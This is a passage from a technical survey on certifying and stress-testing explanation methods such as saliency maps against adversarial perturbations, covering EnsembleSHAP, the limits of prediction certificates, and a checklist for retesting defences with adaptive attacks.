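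A newer method, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), counts modified features instead of measuring distance. It explains random-subspace classifiers, which take a vote among predictions made from random subsets of the features. If each vote uses 10 of 100 words, changing two words doesn't affect 81% of the votes, however drastic the change. This makes it possible to guarantee a minimum detection rate for a given number T of modified features. The guaranteed rate depends on how many subsets vote. The guarantee suits text, where an attacker replaces a few words, but it offers little protection against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly.

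Sarpong and Commey still list certified explanations as an open research direction, along with explainers with an enforced limit on how fast the map can change.

A certificate for a model's prediction can't replace one for its explanation. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves this with a feature v that is zero throughout the test data. The models S = x₁ and S = x₁ + 5v make identical predictions on that data, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and confidence. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 5), and the models' outputs differ whenever v is non-zero. The feature could be a planted trigger, or a sensor that reads zero in normal conditions.

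Shakhovska and colleagues go too far in extending the conclusion to certified adversarial robustness. Their proof covers only quantities computed from predictions on the original data, whereas a prediction attack also evaluates the model at perturbed inputs. If the perturbation budget allows v to change by 0.1, the attack can move the second model's score by an extra 0.5, which may reveal the difference between the two models.

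### Retesting a defence

Perturbations made for the undefended system are a poor test of a defence, because an attacker can adapt to it. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked their smoothed maps directly. In 100 targeted attacks, the smoothed maps ended up less like the target than unsmoothed ones did, even though the perturbations were as large or larger. But the attacks on gradient maps may not have been equally strong, because the search seems to have taken 500 steps for smoothed maps and 1,500 steps at four times the learning rate for unsmoothed ones. The comparison for LRP is fairer because the settings were the same.

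A retest should adapt the attack to the defence:

- **Adversarial or explanation-guided training:** run both attacks again from scratch on the new network. If training used perturbations aimed at the label, include an explanation attack with a different objective.
- **Softplus smoothing:** compute the map on the smoothed copy with the same β that users get, and check the predicted class on the original network.
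- **SmoothGrad:** at each step, average the attack's gradient over several fresh noise samples. If the network uses ReLU, search on a softplus copy with a large β. Then measure the result on the original network with new random seeds.
- **Certificates:** attack the smoothed map inside the certified radius. Random sampling allows a small, stated chance of error, but more failures than that mean the code or the proof is wrong.

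The tester should attack the defended system with at least as many steps and restarts as the undefended one, using the same norm and budget. The tester should also try an attack that doesn't use gradients, since a defence may only have made the gradients less useful. If the defence changes the network, the tester needs to measure clean accuracy, robust accuracy and explanation stability again. If it changes only the explainer, the two accuracies stay the same, but the tester needs new measurements of stability and faithfulness.
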